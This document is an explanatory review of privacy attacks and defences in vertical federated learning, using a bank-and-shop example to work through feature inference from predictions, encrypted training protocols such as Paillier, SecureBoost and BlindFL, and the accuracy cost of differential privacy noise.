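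Examples aren't always enough to recover the shop's features. If those features were independent and each followed the same bell curve around zero, rotating them would leave their overall distribution unchanged, so an attack that only matches distributions couldn't identify the right rotation. The bank would also need labels, correlations with its own columns or a few known customers. This may partly explain why hijacking performed poorly against dense encoders, which allow more rotations.

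### What changes when the companies know each other

Much research still assumes that the active party follows the protocol. *CausShield* (2026), for example, calls honest-but-curious behaviour the widely used assumption. The assumption is more plausible for a bank and a shop with a contract than for strangers on the internet. In their survey *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, Khan and Michalas (2025) note that active attacks give the attacker more control but are easier to detect than passive ones. A bank that manipulates training leaves evidence in the gradients it sends the shop, and could lose its partner and face legal claims.

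An audit could make that evidence much more useful. An honest gradient can be calculated from the activations, the label and the top model. If the contract required the bank to keep each version of its model, an independent auditor could recalculate a random sample of gradients and compare them with the shop's copies. In principle, this would expose URVFL even if its gradients looked normal, as long as the auditor could confirm the labels and check that the stored model predicts defaults. None of these studies tested such an audit.

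The shop can also limit access to the sample data an attacker needs. Yao and colleagues justify their assumptions partly by noting that attackers often have samples of the target data for validation. A shop that sends a prospective partner a few thousand complete records to demonstrate their quality may be supplying examples for a later attack.

For tabular data, a bank may have little reason to risk manipulating training. On the credit data, URVFL had an error of 0.419, compared with 0.533 for SDAR, which follows the protocol and leaves no trace in the gradients. Contracts do less to deter a rogue employee or an intruder who has taken over the bank's server, because neither has the bank's reputation to protect.

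## Do the model's predictions alone reveal private features?

If the bank knows the model's weights and the shop contributes few features, the bank can calculate those features exactly from the probabilities the model produces for a customer. Encrypting the exchange doesn't prevent this, because the bank needs the probabilities to make its decisions.

Luo and colleagues assumed a perfectly secure protocol, in which the bank never sees an activation or a gradient. The bank receives the finished model. For each new applicant, it also has its own data on that person and the model's confidence scores, which are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible outcome.

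### Solving equations for the shop's features

Logistic regression gives each outcome k a total, which is a weighted sum of all the features:

tₖ = aₖ·x′ + bₖ·x

Here x′ stands for the bank's features, x for the shop's, and aₖ and bₖ for their weights. The model then turns the totals into scores that add up to 1:

vₖ = exp(tₖ) / Σ exp(tⱼ), with the sum running over all the outcomes.

The bank can't recover the totals themselves, because adding the same number to each of them leaves the scores unchanged. But ln vₖ equals tₖ minus a term that is the same for every outcome, so the term disappears when the bank subtracts one log score from another:

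ln vₖ − ln vₖ₊₁ = tₖ − tₖ₊₁

Substituting the weighted sums and moving everything the bank knows to the right gives

(bₖ − bₖ₊₁)·x = ln vₖ − ln vₖ₊₁ − (aₖ − aₖ₊₁)·x′

With c outcomes, the bank gets c − 1 equations. If they are independent, it can solve for up to c − 1 unknown features. Luo and colleagues call this the equality-solving attack.

Suppose a model predicts whether a borrower will repay on time, pay late or default. The bank knows that a customer's income is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't know the customer's spending, s, or share of goods returned, r.

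| Outcome | Weight on income | Weight on spending | Weight on returns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays on time | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.681 |
| Pays late | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.251 |
| Defaults | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.068 |

1. The log scores of the first two outcomes differ by 0.998. Subtracting their weights gives 0.5 + s − r = 0.998, so s − r = 0.498.
2. The log scores of the last two differ by 1.306. Subtracting their weights gives 0.5 + s = 1.306, so s = 0.806.
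3. It follows that r = 0.308.

The true values are 0.8 and 0.3, and the small errors come only from rounding the scores to three decimal places. If the weight on returns for defaulting were 2 instead of 1, both equations would have s − r on the left. They would no longer be independent, so the bank would learn only the difference between the two features.

Luo and colleagues confirmed this on Drive, a dataset of electrical signals from motors with 48 features and 11 outcomes. With 10 features unknown, the attack's error was zero.

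Most lending models have only two outcomes, repayment and default, so the bank gets one equation per customer. A shop that contributes a single feature would reveal its exact value with every prediction, while a shop that contributes ten would reveal one weighted sum of them. Retraining could expose more, because each new version of the model would give the bank another equation if the customer's data stayed the same and the weights changed enough. None of the studies discussed here tested this.

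### What the attack depends on

The bank must know all the weights, including the shop's. It wouldn't know the shop's weights in the basic system described at the start, where the shop keeps its encoder private. Luo and colleagues argue that a bank needs the full model to check that it is reasonable and to interpret its predictions. They acknowledge that hiding the model would mitigate the attacks. The parties could instead give the bank an explanation of each prediction, but Luo and colleagues leave open whether these would also leak features.

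The attack uses only the final weights, the scores and the attacker's partial data, so it works the same however the model was trained. Luo and colleagues therefore trained all their test models centrally and then gave them to the attacker. Someone with the same information would learn just as much if one company had collected all the data and trained the model itself. Vertical training doesn't cause this leak, and encrypting the training can't remove it.

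### More unknown features than equations

When there are too many unknowns, infinitely many sets of features fit the scores. Luo and colleagues choose the set whose values have the smallest sum of squares, which can be a poor guess.

Suppose a two-outcome model leaves the bank with the equation 2s − r = 1.3 for the same customer. Since both features lie between 0 and 1, the bank can be certain that spending is at least 0.65. It could then estimate the features in several ways:

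| Estimate | Spending | Returns | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.52 | −0.26 | 0.196 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.065 |
| Solution closest to 0.5 for both | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.001 |

The equality-solving attack gives an impossible value for the share of returns and does three times worse than a guess that ignores the scores. Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, found the same problem in real data. Always guessing 0.5 mostly beat the attack on two of three real datasets, including the bank marketing data, and on a synthetic one. They conclude that random guessing is not a proper baseline.

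They also proposed the estimate in the last row. It is never less accurate than always answering 0.5, because the true features also satisfy the equation, and moving from 0.5 to the nearest solution either brings the estimate closer to them or leaves it unchanged. It is usually less accurate than it is here. Another version considers only solutions between 0 and 1, and is never less accurate than the simpler one.

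*Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags, 2022) describes a gradient-based attack that searches step by step for features that reproduce a customer's scores. It also works on neural networks and needs only one prediction. With 90% of the features unknown, its error on Drive and on satellite data was between a third and a half of the equality-solving attack's. Rassouli and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to keeping the estimates between 0 and 1. They found that guessing 0.5 for every unknown feature usually beat this attack too.

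### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a customer's data, such as whether income is above a threshold, and each path through the tests ends in a predicted outcome. The tree returns only that outcome, so the bank has no scores to put into equations. The bank can still rule out paths, using what Luo and colleagues call the path restriction attack.

In their example, the bank knows that a customer is 25 and has an income of 2,000. Only two of the tree's five paths are compatible with these facts, and only one of those two ends in the outcome the model predicted. That path requires a deposit above 5,000, so the bank learns a range for the deposit but not the exact amount.

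If several paths remain, the attacker picks one at random. This guess usually becomes less accurate as the number of unknown features grows, but accuracy on Drive stayed steady or rose slightly. Drive has 11 outcomes, so few paths lead to any one of them. The tree may also not use some of the unknown features.

### Learning from many predictions

For neural networks, Luo and colleagues use a generator, a second network that estimates the shop's features. The bank collects predictions for many customers and trains the generator as follows:

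1. It feeds the generator its own features of a customer, together with some random numbers.
2. The generator outputs an estimate of the shop's features.
3. The bank runs its own features and this estimate through the real model.
4. It compares the resulting scores with the customer's real ones and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference.

The attack also works on logistic regression. The bank can't compute gradients through a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so it first trains a neural network to imitate the forest. When 10% of the features were unknown, the attack identified the correct branch more than 80% of the time for forests trained on the bank marketing and Drive data. Collecting more predictions made the attack more accurate.

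Luo and colleagues tested which parts of the attack mattered by removing them one at a time. They used logistic regression on the bank marketing data, with 40% of the features unknown.

| Version of the attack | MSE |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.1216 |
| No penalty for estimates that vary too much | 0.1474 |
| No random numbers | 0.1514 |
| Generator doesn't receive the bank's features | 0.1705 |
| No generator, only the model and its scores | 0.2862 |
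| Random guessing | 0.2459 |

The complete attack does better than always answering 0.5, which would give an error of roughly 0.16 to 0.18, as calculated earlier. Luo and colleagues didn't report the error from guessing each feature's mean, or from a regression that predicts the shop's features from the bank's. Their "naive regression" is the attack without a generator, and it doesn't learn from the bank's features in this way.

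The missing regression matters because the trained generator estimates a customer's features from the bank's own data and random numbers, without using the customer's score. The attack is therefore a form of imputation that learns from scores instead of complete records. If the bank had plenty of complete records, it could train a regression on the true values, which should do at least as well as the generator for new customers. The generator might do better for customers in its training data, because it could partly memorise their individual scores.

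The scores also contain little information in this test. The model has two outcomes and eight unknown features, so each score determines only one weighted sum of the eight. Two generators that predict the same sum fit the scores equally well, however they divide it among the features. The result of 0.1216 shows that a bank without examples can beat a crude guess, but not that the scores revealed much about any individual beyond what the bank's own data would suggest.

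### If the bank doesn't know the shop's weights

Keeping the weights secret may protect the shop less than it expects, because a bank that knows a few customers' full records can build a substitute for the shop's part of the model, as in the earlier attacks on activations. Jiang and colleagues fit the substitute to the model's scores for those customers. For logistic regression, they estimate that the bank needs about as many known records as the shop has features. In their experiments, fewer than 10 records gave satisfactory results for logistic regression, and fewer than 25 did for neural networks. These networks had only eight neurons in each hidden layer, and a larger encoder would probably require more records.

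Yu and colleagues describe another attack, designed for connected devices, that trains a generator without access to the model's weights. The attacker submits its estimated features to the model and compares the returned scores with the real ones. This attack requires the shop to allow such queries.

Rassouli and colleagues found that the bank can infer a single unknown feature without any example records. Suppose it can calculate wx + b for each customer, where x is the shop's feature and w and b are unknown. If w and b are both positive, the customer with the largest result has the highest x, and the customer with the smallest result has the lowest. With enough customers, these two values of x will be close to 1 and 0, and the bank can place everyone else in between. It needs to know only the signs of w and b. In a test on the bank marketing data, the error approached zero within 100 predictions.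 The hidden feature was the employment variation rate, which is an economic statistic rather than a personal fact, but the method would work equally well for spending.

They also propose a defence that leaves the scores unchanged. The shop trains on a secretly transformed version of its features, for instance replacing each value x with 1 − x. A bank that solved the equations from the three-outcome example would then get 0.2 for spending and 0.7 for returns. The defence fails if the bank discovers the transformation, which it might well do here if it knew that few customers send back most of what they buy.

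### Rounding the scores

When Luo and colleagues rounded scores to one decimal place, the equality-solving attack did worse than random guessing, but rounding to three places made little difference. Rounding had little effect on the generator.

Coarse rounding works because the bank's estimate relies on logarithms of the scores. In the three-outcome example, rounding changes the scores to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the bank's estimate of spending falls from 0.81 to 0.60. A score below 0.05 rounds to zero, which has no logarithm. The generator is less sensitive to rounding because it learns broad patterns across many customers, which remain after rounding.

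Rounding this coarsely could make the model much less useful to a lender. An applicant with a 1% chance of default and one with a 4% chance would both get a score of zero, although the lender might want to charge them very different interest rates.

### PRIVEE

Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVEE*, disguise the scores while keeping their order. A trusted coordinator calculates the scores and multiplies each one by a random factor, drawn from a higher range for higher-ranked outcomes. It then subtracts the same number from all of them. For K outcomes, the released value is

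pⱼ = vⱼ(1 + σuⱼ) − 2/K

The coordinator divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal intervals. It draws uⱼ from the top interval for the most likely outcome, from the next one down for the second most likely, and so on. A larger score always gets a larger factor, so the order of the scores can't change. The parameter σ controls how strongly the scores are disguised.

The table applies this to the three-outcome example, with σ = 4.8 and random draws of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A bank that knows the method can calculate a range for the true score from each released value.

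| Outcome | True score | Released value | Range the bank can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays on time | 0.681 | 2.63 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Pays late | 0.251 | 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| Defaults | 0.068 | −0.53 | 0.05 to 0.13 |

Given these ranges, the customer's spending could be anything from about 0.24 to 1. The bank also learns that spending exceeds the share of returns by at least 0.05. If the shop's weights were ten times as large, the same uncertainty about the scores would leave a tenth as much uncertainty about the features.

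Madabushi and colleagues tested PRIVEE on two tables and three image datasets. Against the generative attack at medium strength, it raised the attack's error from 0.133 to 16.1 on Drive and from 0.232 to 6.5 on census income data. PRIVEE never changed the predicted outcome, so accuracy stayed the same. Rounding to one decimal place raised the error on Drive only to 0.143. Adding differential privacy noise with an epsilon of 0.5 raised it to 1.02 but reduced accuracy by 56 percentage points.

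PRIVEE's errors are too large to be a good measure of privacy. If features run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an error of 16 would do far better by always guessing 0.5, which can't give an error above 0.25. The attacker was probably trying to match released values that aren't probabilities. A fairer test would use an attacker who first converts those values back into approximate scores. Madabushi and colleagues left out the equality-solving attack because it needs the original scores. They also report two different errors, 18.1 and 5.5, for what appears to be the same test on handwritten digits.

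The bank can undo the disguise by repeating its request for the same customer, because the coordinator draws new random factors each time. The bank keeps the smallest value it receives for each outcome. With more requests, this value approaches the one that the lowest possible factor would give, and the bank knows that factor. Madabushi and colleagues prove that the expected error after T requests is proportional to 1/(T + 1), and simulations matched this result. In the example, 100 requests would reduce the expected error in each score to between 0.001 and 0.003, which is small enough for the equality-solving attack. The researchers recommend limiting the number of requests. The coordinator could also store its first answer and return it until the customer's data change.

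PRIVEE offers no protection if the coordinator colludes with the bank. It also can't be used where the bank runs the top model itself, as in the basic system, because the bank then calculates the true scores.

A lender may also find the disguised scores hard to use. Rassouli and colleagues point out that a bank with a limited number of loans needs scores to rank applicants. PRIVEE keeps each applicant's outcomes in order of likelihood, but it can change how applicants rank against each other. With two outcomes and the same σ, it can raise one applicant's chance of default from 10% to as much as 34% and leave another's at 20%, so the safer applicant may appear riskier.

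## Does encrypting the exchange protect the features?

Encryption can stop the bank from ever seeing the shop's activations. But many systems decrypt some values during training to save time, and the bank can sometimes use them to reconstruct the shop's features. Even a system that decrypts nothing during training has to give the bank the model's predictions.

### Adding numbers that the other side can't read

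Many vertical systems calculate on encrypted numbers with a form of homomorphic encryption called the Paillier scheme. The owner of the key picks two secret prime numbers and publishes their product, n. To encrypt a number m, anyone can pick a random r and calculate

c = (1 + nm) × rⁿ, keeping only the remainder after division by n²

With the toy primes 3 and 5, n is 15 and n² is 225. The shop encrypts 3 as 53 (using r = 2), and the bank encrypts 4 as 223 (using r = 7). Multiplying 53 by 223 and taking the remainder after division by 225 gives 119. The key's owner raises 119 to the fourth power, which leaves a remainder of 196 after division by 225, then subtracts 1 and divides by 15 to get 13. Multiplying 13 by 4 gives 52, and the remainder after division by 15 is 7, the sum of 3 and 4. The exponent 4 and the multiplier 4 both come from the secret primes. Real keys are around 2,048 bits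 long, so that nobody can find the primes.

Paillier also allows multiplication of an encrypted number by a known one, but not of two encrypted numbers.

Secure multi-party computation lets parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs, often by splitting every number into shares that are each random on their own. Suppose the parties keep only remainders after division by 100. The shop splits its 3 into 62 and 41, and sends the 41 to the bank. The bank splits its 4 into 88 and 16, and sends the 88 to the shop. The shop now holds 62 and 88, which add up to 50, and the bank holds 41 and 16, which add up to 57. Adding these two totals gives 7, the sum of the original numbers.

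To multiply two numbers, the parties need a set prepared in advance, made up of two random numbers and their product, such as 10, 2 and 20. They hold this set only as shares too. To multiply 3 by 4, they reveal the differences 3 − 10 = −7 and 4 − 2 = 2. They then use their shares of the set to calculate 20 + (−7 × 2) + (2 × 10) + (−7 × 2) = 12. They can use each set only once, and producing the sets is slow.

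A bank that knows the total and its own contribution can subtract to find the shop's, as in the earlier example of a customer's debts. A two-party system must therefore hide either the total or the bank's own contribution from the bank.

### Encrypted logistic regression

In vertical logistic regression, each party calculates a partial score for each customer, which is a weighted sum of its own features. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?*, analysed a common way of training this model with encryption. The parties replace the curved logistic function with a straight line, because exponentials are hard to compute on encrypted numbers. For each batch, the bank obtains its gradient as follows:

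1. The shop encrypts its partial score for each customer with its own key and sends the results to the bank.
2. The bank multiplies each encrypted score by its own features of that customer and adds up the results. This gives one encrypted total for each of the bank's features.
3. The bank hides each total behind a random number and sends it to the shop, which decrypts it and sends it back.
4. The bank removes the random numbers and adds the part of the gradient that it can calculate itself.

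The shop obtains its gradient in the same way, with the roles reversed. Nobody decrypts an individual score, but the bank sees the unencrypted totals.

Suppose a batch has two customers. The bank's features are 0.5 and 0.2 for one of them, and 0.3 and 0.6 for the other. If the totals are 0.17 and 0.26, the bank knows that

0.5g₁ + 0.3g₂ = 0.17 and 0.2g₁ + 0.6g₂ = 0.26

The only solution is g₁ = 0.1 and g₂ = 0.4, so the bank has recovered the activations that the encryption was supposed to hide. Hu and colleagues prove that this recovery almost always works for continuous features if the batch has no more customers than the bank has features.

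If the shop has only one feature, the bank can then recover its values. Dividing one customer's score by another's gives the ratio of their values. Comparing a customer's scores at two points in training gives the value itself, except for its sign, and the bank would know the sign of something like spending. With 1,000 batches in each pass through the data, the recovery very probably takes no more than ten passes. If the shop has two or more features, a rotation argument like the earlier one shows that infinitely many tables fit the same scores, so the scores alone don't determine the values.

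Batches usually have more customers than the bank has features. Hu and colleagues used batches of 256 in their experiments, with the 23 features of the credit data divided about equally between the parties. But a malicious bank can create more equations by inventing extra features for each customer and multiplying the encrypted scores by those. The shop expects only one total per real feature, so the bank packs several totals into one number, such as 26,017 for 17 and 26. The random number it adds before decryption hides this from the shop. With a 2,048-bit key, one number can hold 31 totals of 64 bits each, so a bank with 12 features could attack batches of up to 372 customers.

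Hu and colleagues prove that these feature attacks work, but their experiments test only the opposite attack, in which the shop recovers the bank's labels.

The protection also depends on who holds the key. In some systems a coordinator manages the encryption and decryption, and Yu and colleagues note that the active party often takes this role. If the bank holds the only key to the shop's messages, encryption protects them from outsiders but not from the bank.

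### Decision trees

SecureBoost, which Cheng, Fan and colleagues published in 2021, trains a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. To choose a test for the next branch, the parties do the following:

1. The bank calculates gradients for each customer, which measure how the current prediction should change. It encrypts them with its own key and sends them to the shop.
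2. The shop sorts customers into bins by the value of each feature, for instance low, medium and high spending. It adds up the encrypted gradients in each bin and returns the totals.
3. The bank decrypts the totals and works out which dividing line would improve the predictions most.
4. If the best line belongs to one of the shop's features, the shop records the feature and the threshold privately. It tells the bank only which customers go left and which go right.

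The bank therefore learns one fact about every customer at that branch, although it doesn't know what the fact is. If the test is whether someone has ever returned goods, the bank has the yes-or-no column for all those customers. It could work out what the column means from a few customers it knows. Several tests of the same feature would also divide customers into narrower ranges of its values.

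A bank that alters its gradients can learn more from the bin totals. Ye and colleagues mention an attack by Weng and colleagues that encodes "magic numbers" in the gradients. For example, if the bank assigns the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 to four customers, a bin total of 5 can only mean that the bin contains the customers with 1 and 4. The shop can't notice the trick because it sees only encrypted values. According to Hu and colleagues, this attack reveals a partial order of the customers, showing which of them have higher values of a feature.

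The finished tree still needs the shop to say which way each applicant goes, so these disclosures continue after training.

### Neural networks with a shared first layer

*BlindFL* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for neural networks in which the bank sees only the sum of both parties' contributions to the first layer. The system splits every first-layer weight into shares so that neither party knows its own weights, which stops the bank from subtracting its own contribution from the sum.

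Suppose the shop's only feature is spending, with a value of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5, so its contribution is 0.4. The shop's share of the weight is 2.3, and the bank's is −1.8.

1. The bank sends its share in encrypted form. The shop multiplies it by 0.8, which gives an encrypted −1.44, then subtracts a random 5 and returns the result.
2. The bank decrypts this as −6.44. The shop adds the 5 to its own part, 2.3 × 0.8 = 1.84, and gets 6.84. The two numbers add up to 0.4, but each party sees only one of them.
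3. The parties do the same for the bank's feature, which contributes 0.3. The shop ends up with −2 and the bank with 2.3.
4. The shop adds its two numbers and sends the bank the result, 4.84. The bank adds −6.44 and 2.3, and gets 0.7.

The bank feeds the 0.7 into the rest of the network, which it runs without encryption. It encrypts the resulting gradient and sends it back, and the parties use it to update their shares of the weights. Nobody decrypts the shop's activations, and the shop never sees the gradient.

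Fu and colleagues show that infinitely many sets of shop features are compatible with the sum, and prove that an honest-but-curious party learns nothing from the other messages. Like the rotation theorem, the result about the sum doesn't cover a bank that already knows something about the features.

Ye and colleagues point out that the bank can still search the sums for yes-or-no columns. The search has to cover both parties' features, so if each has ten, there are 2²⁰ patterns to try, or about a million. The bank could reduce this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by choosing customers whose bank records are identical. Its own contribution to the sums is then the same for all of them, so subtracting one customer's sums from the others' leaves only the shop's part.

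Knowing some customers' full records would help the bank even more. Suppose training has finished, and the first layer has at least as many outputs as the shop has features, with no redundancy in the shop's weights. If the bank and the shop hold ten features each, the bank needs 20 known customers whose records are linearly independent. It can then write any other customer's sums and bank features as a weighted combination of the same values for those 20 customers. The same combination of their shop records gives the missing features exactly. This works because the layer is linear, and the encryption doesn't prevent it. In logistic regression the layer has only one output, so the bank gets much less information.

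BlindFL also relies on the bank to follow the protocol. A malicious bank could return gradients designed to make the sums easier to decode, as in the hijacking attacks. The shop would find this harder to detect than in an unencrypted system because it can't read the gradients.

### A backward pass that undid the encryption

A protocol can encrypt the activations and then reveal them through another message. In *Split Ways*, Khan, Nguyen and Michalas (2023) trained a split network to classify heartbeats. The client held the recordings and labels, and sent encrypted activations to a server that ran a single linear layer. The client decrypted the server's output and calculated the loss. It then sent the server two unencrypted gradients, one for the layer's output and one for its weights.

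For a single record, each weight's gradient is the output's gradient multiplied by an activation. If the output's gradient is 0.5 and the weights' gradients are 0.4 and 0.15, the server can divide the weights' gradients by 0.5 to get the activations, 0.8 and 0.3. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that sending both gradients leaks the activations. They sent both to keep the server's weights unencrypted, because errors build up over repeated calculations with encrypted weights.

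In *Split Without a Leak*, Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023) demonstrated the attack on batches of five records, to match the five types of heartbeat. The reconstructed activations looked very similar to the real ones, and some closely resembled the original heartbeat signals. Batches of four, which the original experiments used, should be easier to attack. The five output gradients for each record sum to zero, so only four are independent, which is normally enough to solve for four records but not five.

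In the repaired version, the client sends only the gradient of the output. The server calculates the gradient of the weights from the encrypted activations, so its updated weights are encrypted too. To clear the accumulated errors, the server adds a fixed mask to the weights and sends them to the client, which decrypts them and sends them back. The server then removes the mask.

From the published description, this does not seem to resolve the leak, although Nguyen and colleagues say it does. The server knows its weights before and after the update, so it can calculate their gradients. If the weights changed by −0.04 and −0.015 with a step size of 0.1, the gradients were 0.4 and 0.15, which the client was supposed to withhold. The server could then divide by the output's gradient as before. To prevent this, the parties would have to keep the weights encrypted or split them into shares that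 they never combine, as BlindFL does.

### Keeping everything hidden until the end

A fully secure protocol reveals only the result the parties agreed on. In SecureML, which Fu and colleagues use for comparison, the parties split all the features and weights into random shares and do all the training on those shares. Neither party sees any activations, first-layer sums or gradients. This guarantee assumes that both parties follow the protocol.

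Wang and Wu (2024), in *A Study of Secure Algorithms for Vertical Federated Learning*, also describe logistic regression trained entirely on encrypted data, and conclude that this removes the privacy concern. Encryption can remove the concern about messages during training, but someone eventually has to decrypt a prediction to use it.

Splitting the whole table into shares can waste a lot of computing time. Suppose the shop has a column for each of 10,000 products, and a customer has bought 12 of them. Ordinary software can skip the 9,988 zeros. After the split, a zero looks like any other number, so the parties have to process every column. BlindFL avoids this by keeping each party's features on its own computers and splitting only the weights into shares. It can also run the top model jointly, which would hide the first-layer sums, but Fu and colleagues focus on the unencrypted top model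 because it is more efficient.

### Time and communication

Fu and colleagues timed the matrix multiplications needed to train on one batch of 128 records. They also tested a faster version of SecureML in which an independent third party prepares the random numbers for multiplication.

| Dataset and model | BlindFL | SecureML | SecureML with a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, logistic regression | 0.018 s | 0.567 s | 0.003 s |
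| Physics data with few zeros, logistic regression | 0.066 s | 0.178 s | 0.002 s |
| Board game positions, neural network | 1.114 s | 5.703 s | 0.008 s |
| Advertising data with 10 million features, logistic regression | 0.034 s | Ran out of memory | 47.083 s |

At these speeds, BlindFL would take a little over an hour for one pass through the 8 million physics records and more than seven hours for the 100 million advertising records. Using a third party makes SecureML much faster on small tables, but each company must trust the third party not to collude with the other company. Fu and colleagues doubt that such a party exists in practice. They don't report times without encryption.

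The heartbeat experiments do include that comparison. The figures are for one pass through 13,245 recordings.

| System | Time | Data sent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 8.6 s | 0.033 Gb | 88.1% |
| Khan and colleagues, costliest setting | 50,318 s | 37,840 Gb | 85.3% |
| Khan and colleagues, most accurate setting | 14,946 s | 4,490 Gb | 85.4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 8,101 s | 240 Gb | 83.5% |

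Even the repaired system took about 950 times as long as training without encryption and sent about 7,000 times as much data. Nguyen and colleagues say it is 6 times faster than the earlier system and sends 160 times less data, but they compare it with the earlier system's most resource-intensive setting, which used the same size for the main encryption parameter. Compared with the earlier system's most accurate setting, the repaired system was less than twice as fast and sent about 19 times less data. Larger batches reduced the time to 987 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62%. On a second set of heart recordings, one pass took nearly 28 hours, versus 16 seconds without encryption.

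These results date from 2022 and 2023, and newer software and hardware may have reduced the times. The heartbeat tests ran locally, so their times exclude network delays between two companies. Data volume is a more basic problem, because with a 2,048-bit Paillier key, each encrypted value takes up 4,096 bits, 128 times as much as an ordinary 32-bit number, unless the parties pack several values together.

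### What the bank still receives

If nobody ever decrypts the activations, the bank can't train a decoder on them or search them for yes-or-no columns. Keeping the returned gradients encrypted also stops the shop from using them to infer the labels. Everything calculated from the activations, including first-layer sums, batch totals and updated weights, must stay encrypted too.

Encryption doesn't stop the prediction attacks, but the companies can agree on a less revealing result. A secure protocol could compare the probability with a threshold and give the bank only "approve" or "decline", without anyone seeing the probability. The bank would learn much less about the customer's shopping from each application, but it couldn't use the model to rank applicants or set interest rates.

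## How much do noise and compression protect, and what do they cost?

If the shop adds enough noise to each customer's activations to guarantee privacy, the model becomes almost useless. The companies lose much less accuracy if they add the noise later, inside a secure computation. The guarantee then covers training and the finished model, but not the activations computed for each new prediction. Compressing the activations sacrifices little and weakens known attacks, but nobody has proved a limit on what a better attack could recover.

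### Why noise is expensive in vertical learning

Developers mostly use a slightly looser version of the differential privacy inequality given earlier:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

As before, M is a randomised procedure, and the datasets D and D′ differ in one customer's record. The new term, δ, is a small allowance for unlikely results that break the original bound.

The Gaussian mechanism meets this condition by adding random noise from a bell curve. The amount depends on Δ, the most that one customer's record could change the result. For an epsilon of 1 or less, it is enough if the noise has a standard deviation slightly above

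σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With δ at one in 100,000, this comes to about 4.85 × Δ/ε.

In the first worked example, the shop's encoder subtracted the share of goods returned from half of spending. The output lies between −1 and 0.5, so one record can change it by at most 1.5. For an epsilon of 1, the shop would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 7.3. An activation of 0.1 might then reach the bank as 6 or −9. The bank would learn almost nothing about that customer, but the activation would also be almost useless to the model.

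The bank needs a separate activation for each customer, so the shop has to add noise to each one. If the shop published only the average activation of 10,000 customers, it could add the same noise once to their sum, and the average would typically be off by only 0.0007.

Each pass through the data makes this worse. If the activations stayed the same for 100 passes, the bank could average the 100 noisy copies and cut the noise to a tenth. To keep the same overall guarantee, the shop would have to add ten times as much noise on each pass. It could avoid the extra noise by freezing its encoder and sending each customer's noisy activations once for the bank to reuse, but the encoder would then learn nothing from the joint training.

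Vertical learning also rules out a common way to reduce the amount of noise needed, as Jin, Rachuri and colleagues explain in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026). In other settings, developers can pick each batch secretly and at random. A result then reveals less about any customer, because nobody knows whether that customer was in the batch. In vertical learning, the parties have to line up their records, so they all know who is in each batch.

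Jin and colleagues measured how noise on each activation affects accuracy. They split the photographs in CIFAR-10 between two parties and trained for 100 passes over the data. Without noise, the model classified 93.5% of photographs correctly. With an epsilon of 1, accuracy fell to 10.3%, about the same as guessing (10%). With an epsilon of 10, which adds less noise, it was still only 28.2%.

### Protecting a customer from the bank, or from users of the model

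The bank could analyse the activations it receives from the shop during training, and anyone who later obtains the finished model could study it for traces of individual customers. Adding noise to the activations limits both risks, because nothing the bank does with the noisy values afterwards can weaken the privacy guarantee.

If the bank instead adds noise to the top model's gradients, it can first sum the gradients over a whole batch, so it needs far less noise for each customer. This protects customers from users of the finished model but not from the bank, which has already seen their activations. Protecting them from both with this little noise requires someone other than the bank to do the summing.

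### Noise inside a secure computation

Jin and colleagues, who work at the payments company Visa, give this job to three servers run by separate organisations. In the simplest version, the encoders are already trained and stay fixed:

1. The shop and the bank each run their encoder once on every customer. They split the activations and the labels into random-looking shares and send these to the servers.
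2. At the start of each pass, the servers jointly shuffle the customers, so that no server knows the order.
3. Working only on shares, they calculate how each customer in a batch would change the top model's weights.
4. They shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, which caps one customer's influence.
5. They add up the batch's gradients and add Gaussian noise. They also generate this noise as shares, so nobody can subtract it.
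6. They update the top model and repeat. Only the final model is ever put back together from its shares.

The shuffle restores the secrecy that vertical learning normally loses. A second version skips the shuffle and uses correlated noise, in which later noise partly cancels earlier noise. A third version also trains the encoders. The servers send each party a noisy gradient for the whole batch, and the party uses it to estimate each customer's gradient.

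The guarantee depends on everyone following the protocol and on no two servers pooling what they see, because two colluding servers could reconstruct every activation. A bank and a shop would therefore need to find at least one outside organisation that they both trust, as they would with the faster version of SecureML.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten letters, with each image split between two parties. The encoders were pretrained on public images from ImageNet or CIFAR-100, and the top model was a single layer. The table gives the accuracy of the shuffled version after 20 passes, with δ at one in 100,000.

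| Images | Encoders trained on | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 90.0% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.4% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| Letters | ImageNet | 94.1% | 79.2% | 78.4% | 74.0% |
| Letters | CIFAR-100 | 93.8% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 78.6% |

The private model is 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate here, but noise may not be the main reason. The model without privacy also trained its encoders, while the private one kept them fixed. In the second row, raising epsilon from 1 to 10 allows much less noise but adds only half a point, and accuracy stays almost ten points below the unprotected model. Most of that gap probably comes from the frozen encoders and the shortened gradients. Jin and colleagues don't report a non-private model with frozen encoders, which would have shown how much freezing them lowers accuracy.

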